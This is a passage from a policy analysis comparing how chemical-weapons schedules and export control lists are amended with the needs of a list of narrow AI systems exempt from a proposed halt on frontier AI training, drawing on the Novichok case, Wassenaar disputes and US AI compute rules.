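The change from CTP to APP began with a review in 2004 and took effect in April 2006. Eleven months later the bureau had to correct the new rule, according to Justia's *Industry and Security Bureau March 22, 2007* (2007), partly because the rule still referred to missile controls that it had abolished. The 2006 rule had fixed an older mistake of the same kind. A clause exempting computers below 500 MTOPS from a notice to Congress had stayed in the regulations long after the control limit passed that figure, because officials overlooked the clause each time they raised the limit.

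The first chip rule left the H800 legal to sell for about a year. Its replacement was due to take effect in November 2023, but in late October the government told Nvidia that the new licence requirements already applied to the A800 and H800. The government took almost another year and a half to act on the H20. The United States could move this fast only because it acted alone, since CSIS estimates that a new Wassenaar entry can take up to three years. In reply to a comment on the replacement rule, the bureau said that it had kept the link-speed test, but the revised entry doesn't contain one.

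Delay in closing a gap matters more for a halt on training than for controls on chip sales. Closing a gap in export rules stops later shipments, and the chips already sold wear out. If a developer uses a gap to train a dangerous model, closing the gap afterwards doesn't remove the model. Drafters of an exemption would therefore need to leave a wider margin than the chip rules do, especially since developers may also split or disguise their runs.

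In 2023 the bureau asked for ideas on exempting chips by limiting what they can physically do. Its example was a sealed set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with one another but send or receive no more than one gigabyte a second outside the set. Each chip would check a cryptographic signature from the others, which would make it difficult to connect more. People could still train small and medium-sized models, but nobody could join thousands of the chips to train a very large one.

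For a halt at the level MIRI proposes, 256 chips would be too many. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 256 would take about six weeks. A set of 16 would work better if the drafters also limited how long one run could last.

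## How are the lists changed, and how long does it take?

The United States could replace its first chip rule within about a year because it needed no other government's consent. Under a worldwide halt, many governments would share the list of exempt AI and would have to agree on each change, as they already do for the international control lists. The chemical treaty sets a deadline for almost every step of a change, while the export control regimes set no deadlines and change their lists only when every member agrees.

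### How the chemical treaty changes

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the treaty's principles much harder to change than its lists. To amend an article, such as the one defining chemical weapons, at least a third of the members must ask for a special conference within 30 days of receiving the proposal. At the conference, more than half of all members must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. The amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

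The annexes can change by a simplified procedure if the change concerns only administrative or technical matters. All changes to the schedules follow this route, but the rules on challenge inspections can't. The steps are:

1. A member state sends its proposal to OPCW's Director-General, who passes it on to all members.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would do to the treaty and its operation.
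3. Within 90 days, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection.
4. Members have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
5. If any member objects, the Conference of all members decides at its next session. It seeks consensus, but a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough.
6. A change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of its approval, unless the Council or the Conference sets another period.

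An unopposed change that used every deadline in full would take 420 days. Silence counts as consent, so governments with no opinion don't have to do anything. An objection can delay a change but can't defeat it without the votes of other members.

### The Novichok case

The schedules did not change between April 1997 and June 2020. For much of that time, published accounts claimed that Soviet scientists had worked on the Novichok nerve agents. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011. The published chemical structures contradicted one another, and nobody could confirm that any of them was a real Novichok.

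On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury chemical. In April, Guatemala asked whether Article XV might apply, and Russia urged the Director-General to draft changes to the schedules. But only a member state can formally propose a change, and none did until 16 October, 226 days after the attack.

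| Date | Event | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 | 0 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposals | 45 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the joint proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends adopting the joint proposal | 90 |
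| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes to reject Russia's proposals | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first recommendation and Burundi to the second | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 600 |

In January, Russia dissociated itself from the Council's consensus but did not oppose the decision. It submitted its counter-proposal as a package of five elements. Kelle explains that the Council rejected the package largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one element did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the joint proposal with about five days of the 90-day period left, so the matter had to wait for the Conference in November.

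In the meantime, Russia modified its proposal and suggested merging the two texts. The states could not agree on a merged version, but the Conference adopted both at once by consensus. According to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Conference also formally found that the joint proposal met the guidelines for Schedule 1.

The objections delayed the joint proposal by roughly eight months, since it could otherwise have taken effect in about October 2019. The dispute also made Schedule 1 longer. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) contains four new entries, two from the joint proposal and two from Russia's. National law can add delay. The treaty sets one date for everyone, but the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change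 took effect for Canada, one of the three countries that proposed it.

The new entries were out of date within months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and samples that the OPCW collected at Germany's request contained a nerve agent that was on no schedule. Its structure combined features of several chemicals that states had just added. Kelle takes this as evidence that lists have limits, and recommends that member states reaffirm the general purpose criterion, under which the poisoning was illegal regardless of what the schedules listed.

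An exemption list for AI would fail differently from a dual-use control list, because the halt would forbid new kinds of system by default. The danger would come from systems that fit an old description but can do much more than the drafters expected. Training them would remain exempt until the list changed, unless a purpose test also applied.

### An exemption created by amendment

The treaty's members have also used an annex change to loosen the 30-day notice rule for sending saxitoxin abroad. Shellfish can accumulate this toxin, and laboratories use tiny samples of it to check whether seafood is safe.

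OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) records a September 1998 meeting where scientists from six countries described their legitimate uses of the toxin and how the transfer rules affected their work. The relaxed rule for medical and diagnostic samples of up to five milligrams took effect a little over 13 months later, on 31 October 1999. Because the people who needed the exemption had explained what it had to cover, the drafters could make it very narrow.

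Countries changed their laws at different speeds. According to OPCW (2000), Finland was the first country to report that it had changed its law, and it timed the change to take effect on the same day as the treaty's. More than three years later, Germany's upper house of parliament was still dealing with the German version (Bundesrat, *Drucksache 255/03*, 2003). This delay did little harm because it only kept an old restriction in place for longer. If the amendment had closed a dangerous gap, the same delay would have left that gap open in Germany after other countries had closed it.

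### The yearly cycle of the export control regimes

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group change their lists in a yearly cycle. Member governments submit proposals, technical experts discuss them in meetings, and a plenary of all the members adopts the changes the experts have agreed on. All three groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. Once a change is adopted, each government has to write it into its own law.

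The Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary usually meets in Vienna in December. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates to entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed entries on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and lighting systems, which they now considered to have "no military significance". The next plenary is due in December 2026.

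These changes took effect in European Union law on 20 November 2026, 351 days after the plenary ended. Several of the changes from the regimes relaxed thresholds, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). For one common type of industrial laser, the general power threshold rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350.

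The Australia Group tightened its entry on machines that build strands of DNA and RNA. The entry used to cover machines that can build strands longer than 1,500 bases (the units of the genetic code). The threshold is now 500, regardless of the machine's error rate. The change shows that members can still agree on stricter rules when none of them has a reason to object. It may have helped that Russia is not a member.

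### The Wassenaar deadlock

Russia has vetoed several additions to Wassenaar's dual-use list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although members have still agreed on small updates (SIPRI, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*). The European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the regimes agreed in 2024.

Some governments then wrote their own lists. *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and notes that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A company could therefore need a licence to export a quantum computer from one EU country but not from its neighbour.

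EU law partly makes up for this by allowing a member state to require licences for items on another member's list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the compilation published in July included entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. But each government decides whether to use this power, so gaps may remain.

A common EU list without Wassenaar's approval posed a legal problem. According to WorldECR (2025), the Commission believes the EU lacks the authority to impose uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on surveillance technology. Wassenaar's members are individual countries, not the EU.

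In January 2024 the Commission proposed a way around this. The member states would all make the same commitment, and the Commission would then use its existing power to add the items to the EU list. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The new list took effect on 15 November 2025 and, for the first time, included items that the regimes had not agreed, such as quantum computers, advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Their codes contain numbers in the 500s to distinguish them from the regimes' entries.

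The first use of the route around the veto took 661 days from the Commission's proposal to the new list, but the second was quicker. The member states reported a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting entries took effect 219 days later, on 20 November. They cover data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The United States had adopted the figures 1,600 and 5.92 three years earlier, in October 2023. Nvidia's A100, which was already on sale in 2020, fell below the EU's 2025 threshold of 6,000 and came under the common list only with this update.

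The EU also loosened one of its own entries in the same update. Quantum computers stay on the list, but a general entry no longer covers the know-how for developing, producing or using them. Correcting a year-old entry like this is easier when the governments that wrote it don't need Russia's agreement. Norway isn't an EU member but copies the list into its own regulations, and was expected to do so again, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

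This solution would be harder to use under a halt on AI training. Russia could not stop other countries from controlling their own companies' exports, and those companies make many of the items in question. If the United States or China blocked a change to the list of exempt AI, a coalition of other countries could bind only its own members, and the most dangerous training runs would probably take place in the country that had refused.

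### Comparing these speeds with AI

Researchers often measure AI progress by the longest task a system can complete, judged by how long it would take a skilled person. According to several estimates from 2026, that length doubles about every four months. The table applies this rate to the list changes described above.

| Change | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents, from proposal to effect | 600 | 4.9 | 30 times |
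| Change to a chemical schedule, unopposed, with every deadline used in full | 420 | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Saxitoxin, from seminar to effect | 403 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Wassenaar's 2025 changes, from plenary to EU law | 351 | 2.9 | 7 times |
| EU-only entries of 2026, from commitment to effect | 219 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| EU-only entries of 2025, from commitment to effect | 176 | 1.4 | 2.7 times |

At this rate, if the best systems could do one-hour tasks when a government proposed a change as contentious as the Novichok one, they could do tasks of about 30 hours by the time the change took effect. With a doubling time of seven months instead, task length would grow about sevenfold in 600 days, and with three months it would grow more than ninetyfold. The measurements mostly come from software tasks, and many of the tests are too easy for the newest systems.

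Task length is also the wrong measure for some purposes. A system that works for 30 hours without help is not necessarily 30 times as dangerous as one that works for an hour. The figures also describe the most capable general models, and a tumour detector may improve much more slowly. A halt would presumably slow the general models too. However, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on computation would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving.

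For a list based on FLOP, the more useful comparison is how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls. At the yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls by a factor of about six in 600 days, so a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of that period would produce a model that needed 6 × 10^24 at the start. This is much less than a thirtyfold increase, but it is enough to make a modest threshold generous while governments are still discussing it.

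The treaty also left people unprotected for less than the full 600 days. The last 180 days were a deliberate waiting period, which gave governments time to change their laws, and the general purpose criterion made Novichoks illegal as weapons throughout. If a halt had a similar purpose test, its list could be updated more slowly than if it relied on FLOP alone.

### Faster designs and what they cost

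The MIRI draft allows urgent changes to take effect immediately, but they lapse after thirty days unless approved. Thirty days is only a quarter of a doubling time, so officials could respond to a new training method before many developers had used it. The disruption falls on companies that follow the rules. A hospital group two weeks into a permitted run might have to stop it, then learn a month later that the change had lapsed. A government that disliked a change might be able to end it just by delaying the vote.

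This design suits restrictions better than exemptions. A mistaken restriction that lapses after a month causes only a month's delay, but a mistaken exemption may last long enough for a developer to train a dangerous model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so a developer with that many could finish two such runs in thirty days.

Another option is to give each exemption an expiry date. Finke considers fixed time limits for a whole agreement, ending in a conference where members vote on whether to extend it. Finke rates them highly because everybody can tell when the date has arrived and because earlier treaties offer good precedents. But AI developers who expect the limits to end will use the remaining time to prepare, and the deadline would give companies an obvious moment to lobby governments.

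These incentives would partly reverse for an individual exemption. A developer that feared losing its exemption would hurry to train its largest model before the expiry date. Officials could reduce the rush by limiting the total computation each exempt developer may use in a year. Expiry dates would also create a lot of work, since even harmless weather models would need their exemptions renewed, and overworked officials might approve renewals without checking them closely.

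Governments can also delegate the power to change a list, as the EU does. The European Commission adopts a new list, and the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers each have two months to object, which either can extend by two more. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the dates of six list updates between 2021 and 2025. Those updates took between 63 and 91 days from adoption to publication, and the 2026 update took 66.

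The process is fast partly because the Commission can list only what member states have already committed themselves to control. The difficult negotiations happen earlier and do not count towards the 66 days. Delegating the power to set AI thresholds would save more time, but governments would have to accept thresholds they had not agreed to.

Parliament and the Council gave the Commission this delegated power for five years from September 2021, and it renews automatically unless either of them objects. The Commission had to report on its use of the power by December 2025 but did not send the report until 24 July 2026, less than seven weeks before the five years ended. Automatic renewal may therefore get very little scrutiny.

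Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax a compute limit. If the council had to judge the overall risk of catastrophe from AI, governments might disagree with its answer and see it as a threat to their sovereignty. Finke suggests asking narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of specific safety problems. An expert body for exemptions could similarly decide whether a model accepts only X-ray images, which is much easier and faster to settle than whether the model is safe. This helps only if governments have chosen a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

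### Narrowing an exemption faster than widening it

Governments need a quicker procedure for narrowing an exemption than for widening one, because delay in narrowing is worse and harder to reverse. When they are slow to widen an exemption, useful systems arrive late. People may die because a diagnostic model is delayed, but governments can make up some of the loss by approving it later. When they are slow to narrow an exemption, any general system that a developer trains in the meantime will still exist after the exemption is narrowed.

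The existing procedures mostly don't distinguish between tightening controls and loosening them. Article XV sets the same deadlines for adding a nerve agent as for easing the transfer of saxitoxin, and the export regimes require consensus for both additions and removals. If a list of exempt AI also required consensus for both, a deadlock over adding a category would leave it forbidden, which is the cautious result, but a single government could block the removal of a dangerous exemption to protect its own companies.

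EU general export authorisations let companies ship certain listed goods to certain countries without individual licences, so they work much like exemptions. EU law provides an urgent procedure for removing a country from them, but not for adding one. The Commission removed Russia on 3 May 2022, more than two months after the invasion of Ukraine, and published the decision the next day.

The EU's sanctions on Russia ban exports of everything on the dual-use list, so the items added in November 2026 came under the ban on the same day. An item removed from the dual-use list may still be banned, because the sanctions also have their own list.

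Companies' incentives are another reason to widen the exemption more slowly than to narrow it, since many would profit from a wider exemption and hardly any from a narrower one. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the risk had fallen. Slower widening gives officials time to check the evidence these companies produce.

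Fast narrowing can also be abused. A government could cite a safety concern to suspend the exemption that a rival country's carmaker relied on, while its own carmaker kept training. MIRI's thirty-day lapse would limit the damage, provided nobody could repeat the suspension without new evidence. The rule would also have to specify what happens to runs already in progress. If they could continue, developers would start large runs as soon as they heard officials were considering a restriction. If they all had to stop, companies might avoid expensive narrow projects. Pausing them, with the partly trained weights under inspectors' control, would cost less than cancelling them and would leave developers nothing to gain by rushing.

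## What happened when governments wrote list entries for software and AI models?

Governments have tried at least five times to describe AI, or software that raises similar problems, precisely enough to regulate it. Two of these descriptions are Wassenaar entries that still apply. The United States wrote the other three on its own. It gave one an expiry date, revoked another and withdrew the third before anyone had to comply. None was an exemption, but each had to specify which systems it covered.

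### "Neural computers"

The control lists have covered AI hardware since the 1990s. Entry 4A004 in the UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025), taken from Wassenaar, still includes "neural computers". A technical note defines them as devices that mimic the behaviour of neurons and are "distinguished by their hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on earlier data. A related electronics entry has long listed "neural network integrated circuits" without defining them.

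Under the definition, a neural network is a special machine whose circuits change as it learns. Developers instead ran neural networks as programs on chips designed for arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 stores a model's weights as numbers in memory and updates them by multiplying and adding, while its circuits stay the same. On a natural reading, then, the chips that train frontier models are not neural computers, and the United States needed a separate entry for them in 2022. The definition better fits experimental chips such as Intel's Loihi, whose circuits can adjust the connections between artificial neurons.

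The entry also has no threshold. It covers a laboratory device with a dozen artificial neurons, but not a data centre full of H100s. This has presumably done little harm, because few companies sell neural computers and other entries now cover the important chips. An exemption that defined narrow AI by how it is built would become just as outdated, and developers of narrow systems would notice much sooner, because they would have to keep using the old designs or give up the exemption.

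### "Intrusion software"

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the tools behind commercial spyware. Britain had proposed the control after reports that European companies, including the makers of FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team, were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

The members defined "intrusion software" by what it does. It must be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. It must also do at least one of the following:

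- extract data from a computer or other networked device, or alter the data on it;
- change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the device runs instructions from outside.

The lists control the systems that create, deliver and direct intrusion software, along with the know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. If they did control it, someone who carried an infected phone across a border might need a licence.

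Security researchers objected that the definition also described their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually proves it is real by writing an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw. Most exploits make the program run instructions supplied from outside. When the researcher explains the exploit to the program's maker so the maker can fix the flaw, that explanation could count as know-how for developing intrusion software.

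The dispute grew in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused licences for products that could use flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Under American law, explaining controlled know-how to a foreign colleague in the same office can also count as an export. Google estimated it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. The department received nearly 300 comments and did not adopt the proposal. Japan had already implemented the controls, and later that year HP withdrew its support from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

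In 2016 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, with security specialists such as Katie Moussouris advising its delegation. Members failed to agree that year but made several changes in December 2017. The main change exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means giving information about an attack to those dealing with it. Members also narrowed the control on systems that operate or communicate with intrusion software, so that it covered only those used for the software's "command and control".

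The release therefore depends on who receives the information and why. A researcher in London can send a full account of a flaw to Microsoft's security team without a licence, but may need one to sell the same account to a broker abroad. Governments kept the right to check that people who use the release qualify for it. The United States brought the revised controls into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed on them.

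The controls reached some of their intended targets. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's worldwide export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the strictness of a licensing rule depends on the government that applies it. Israel, for example, approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

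The drafters described the function accurately but overlooked how many harmless people needed to perform it. An exemption for AI could fail in the opposite way, by describing a function that general models also perform. For instance, "able to interpret medical images" describes a tumour detector but also most of today's leading chatbots. The 2017 release offers little help here because it depends on there being a recipient, and a training run has none.

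A neighbouring entry, 5A004.b, is drafted more carefully. It covers tools for breaking into locked phones, but only if they both extract raw data from a device and get around its access controls. Its notes exempt products that are "specially designed and limited to" jail-breaking, which means removing the restrictions that a phone's maker has placed on its owner. The words "limited to" are useful because a tool that can also copy the phone's contents does not qualify for the exemption, whatever its maker designed it for.

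### Software for finding objects in satellite images

In January 2020 the United States put a single narrow AI tool on its control list. The Commerce Department used a temporary class of entries, which it reserves mainly for unlisted items that offer a significant military or intelligence advantage. Entry 0D521 covered software specially designed for "training a Deep Convolutional Neural Network to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery" and point clouds. A convolutional network is a design that long dominated image recognition, and a point cloud is a set of measured positions in space, such as a laser scan of a landscape. The software needed a licence for every destination except Canada if it did all of the following:

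1. It gave users a graphical interface for marking objects in the images, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. It adjusted the examples of the object to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network to detect the object from these examples.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

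An analyst might, for example, mark a few dozen missile launchers in satellite photographs, and the software would learn to find others. An engineer could probably tell from a product's manual whether it met the entry, but no one could do that with MIRI's carve-out for medical technology. The entry is also narrow enough to exclude most mapping software.

The 0D521 entry was easy to avoid. It covered only software that had every listed feature, so a company could replace the graphical interface with typed commands, skip the colour adjustment or use a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The entry also covered only the software that did the training, so a company that trained a launcher detector in the United States could have exported the finished detector without a licence under 0D521.

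The same structure, with conditions joined by "and", would be much stronger in an exemption. Suppose that a halt exempted tumour detectors that accept only scans, return only a fixed set of diagnoses and train only on labelled medical images. A developer that dropped one of these features would lose the exemption, so each added condition would be one more thing to prove. Two details of the American entry would still be bad to copy. It named one network design, and an exemption that did the same would lock hospitals into that design. It also had no "limited to", so a product could meet all four conditions and do much more besides.

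Entries in this class normally last one year. The department can usually extend them only twice, while the United States seeks agreement from the other members of a regime. It extended this entry in January 2021 and January 2022, so the entry reached the usual limit in January 2023. Wassenaar never adopted it. When such an entry expires, the item moves to the residual class of American goods, which need no licence for most destinations.

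### Reporting above 10^26 and 10^23 operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports instead of licences. Companies had to tell the government about the training of potential "dual-use foundation models", how they protected the weights, and what they found when they tested the models for dangerous abilities. The order defined such a model as one that:

- is trained on broad data, generally without human labels;
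- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is useful in a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is one of the more careful attempts to define a general model in a government document, and reversing it would give a fair description of narrow AI. But only one of its criteria, the number of parameters, can be measured before training. The order therefore set an interim rule until the Commerce Department could define technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning the sequences that make up DNA, RNA and proteins.

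The order was meant to cover the generation of general models after GPT-4, since no known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed it. The biological threshold covered models straight away. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, which generates new proteins and took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That was ten times the biological threshold and about one per cent of the general one. It is also just above the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft, so the draft would forbid ESM3, a narrow model, unless it made an exception.

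The lower limit for protein models makes narrowness a reason for more supervision. This makes sense if the worry is misuse, as with the drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules, but a halt aimed at superintelligence would set a higher limit for protein models than for general ones. Drafters of an exemption have to decide which of these dangers it should address, and a clause that exempts anything "safe", as MIRI's does, fails to distinguish between them.

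The order's weak point was the word "primarily", which it didn't define. If it meant more than half of the data, a developer training a protein model with 10^25 operations could add ordinary text until biological sequences made up only 49 per cent. The reporting threshold would then be a thousand times higher, and the developer would not have to report the model.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

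### Model weights above 10^26 operations

A week before the order ended, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also set quotas for AI chips, created the first control list entry for AI models themselves. Entry 4E091 covers "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Parameters here means the model's weights. The bureau wanted to keep the weights from hostile governments and terrorists, because anyone who has them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

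The entry required a licence to export the weights to any country, and officials would normally refuse one. An exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 friendly places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, but these companies had to meet security conditions to receive the weights anywhere else. Customers outside these places could still use the models over the internet.

The bureau chose computation as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures when they appeared. It noted that developers set a fixed budget of operations before they start training, which would make the measure useful for a halt too. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign companies. The threshold reflects where a control could still work, so models below it aren't necessarily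 harmless.

### How the entry counted operations

The entry includes a worked example of how to calculate training FLOP. In a simple network with N weights, running one piece of data forwards takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6 × N × D operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^23 operations, which matches the published estimates.

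The count included later training as well as the first run. Developers often train a small model on text or answers that a larger one has written, so the count also had a rule to stop them from hiding computation in a second model. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the operations spent generating that data were added to the count. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, all the operations spent training it were added too.

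An AI halt would need a rule like this, because otherwise a developer could pass much of a large model's ability to a small one and report only the small model's training run. But the rule could also greatly overstate the training behind harmless models. If a hospital group used a closed general model to label its X-rays, its tumour detector's total would include that model's whole training run and might exceed 10^24 many times over. A fairer rule might count the larger model only when it supplies open-ended text, not when it just chooses from a short list of diagnoses.

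### The release for published weights and the moving line

The entry didn't control published weights. At the time, the bureau knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. The entry also exempted models made by further training a published model, if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the moving line described next, whichever is higher. The bureau's explanation at the front of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.

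The moving threshold exempted closed models that were no better than models anyone could download. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one could be downloaded. Officials would work out how many operations the best published methods needed to match the strongest published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. Exporters could rely on government guidance or ask the bureau for a ruling.

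Suppose that the strongest published model took 8 × 10^25 operations and that no published method could match it with fewer. The entry would then have these results:

| Model | Operations that count | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model trained from scratch | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same model after its developer publishes it | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| The same model, still closed, after a rival publishes one that needs 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
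| Published model with 2.2 × 10^25 of private further training | 1.02 × 10^26 | No under the entry, yes under the explanation |
| Published model with 4 × 10^25 of private further training | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Small model (3 × 10^25) trained mostly on data from a closed one (9 × 10^25) | At least 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The third row would work very badly in a halt, because one company could raise the limit for everyone else by publishing a very capable model. The limit also could not fall, because the bureau specified that it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements" so that exporters could plan. Under a halt, such improvements are the reason to lower the limit, as Scher and colleagues propose.

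The threshold had a gap even as an export control. The bureau acknowledged that closed developers had secret methods that produced better models from the same computation. Such a developer could beat the strongest published model with fewer operations than the published methods needed, and its model would still count as the weaker one under the entry. An exemption measured in FLOP would have the same gap, since the most skilled developers could train the strongest models within the limit.

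The AI model entry had no exemption for medicine, driving or any other field. It didn't need one, because hardly any narrow system is trained with close to 10^26 operations, the entry's threshold. MIRI's proposed limit is a hundred times lower, at 10^24 operations, and a protein model already exceeds it.

Entry 4E091 never restricted anyone. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its officers not to enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the offence to countries outside the favoured group. It didn't fault the definition, but because the rule was never enforced, nobody knows how well the counting rules would have worked in practice.

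### Rules since 2025

The 10^26 threshold has lasted longer than both rules that introduced it. A California law of September 2025 uses it to decide which developers must publish safety plans. Like 4E091, the law counts compute from later training as well as from the first run.

The European Commission has gone further in describing what a narrow model is. Its July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They give examples of models that exceed 10^23 FLOP without being general-purpose, such as ones trained only to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. Developers of such narrow models are exempt, but only from duties such as documentation. The exemption depends first on the kind of output a model produces, which officials can check in the design.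 Models that produce the listed kinds of output, such as speech transcribers, are exempt only if they can do no more than "a narrow set of tasks", and the guidelines illustrate that limit with examples instead of setting a measurement.

The export lists have moved towards hardware. Britain's list, for example, now has an entry (4A507) for computers that contain certain advanced chips. Neither Britain's list nor the EU's has an entry for the weights of a trained model.

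### SIPRI's analysis and its proposed entries

Even without such an entry, the lists can control AI, but only if it is linked to a listed item, such as the equipment it belongs to. According to SIPRI, a model can count as either software or know-how. The Wassenaar definition of technical data includes formulae, diagrams and models, so it could "conceivably" cover algorithms, training data and trained AI models.

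The British list, for example, covers sonars that detect swimmers and divers if they can "automatically classify" them, have a range of more than 530 metres, locate them to within 15 metres and use pulses with a bandwidth above 3 kHz. If a company collected thousands of labelled recordings to teach such a sonar to tell a diver from a seal, the recordings could count as know-how "required" for the controlled performance. Engineers can measure what the AI does in this case because it is part of a machine with a stated range and accuracy.

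To help exporters classify a model, SIPRI looks for signs of its purpose at each stage of development: setting goals, preparing data, choosing algorithms and training. Many arms makers collect and label their own data or commission custom datasets, which makes a military purpose easier to see. The method is much less useful for general-purpose models sold off the shelf, which weapons makers may also use. SIPRI concludes that export controls can't cover all such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

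This limitation is less of a problem for an exemption, because the developer would be asking for permission. A company building a tumour detector should easily be able to produce a written goal, labelled scans and a test plan that all concern tumours, while a company building a general model would have to forge them. An official could also compare the data with the size of the training run, much as chemical inspectors compare quantities with a declared purpose.

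SIPRI makes four suggestions. States could say more clearly which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. They could publish guidance on when a model or data set counts as "specially designed" or "required", and they could extend controls on military users to more high-risk destinations. They could also add entries, at Wassenaar or in the EU, for particular sensitive kinds of AI such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make training data and models easier to classify.

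SIPRI doesn't propose any figures, but facial recognition is a sensible starting point because engineers already know how to score it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a public test of how often an algorithm misses a true match at a fixed rate of false matches. An entry could combine that error rate with the number of faces the system can search. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored record, whereas a police system may search millions, so a limit on the number of records would exempt the phone however accurate it was. The maker could later increase the number of records a system can search through a software update, so the entry would have to cover updates as well.

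## Does an AI model have properties that a list could measure?

An entry for facial recognition could work because it is a single task with an agreed score. An exemption for narrow AI would have to establish something harder, namely that a model lacks general ability. The argument for borrowing control lists for this job has four premises:

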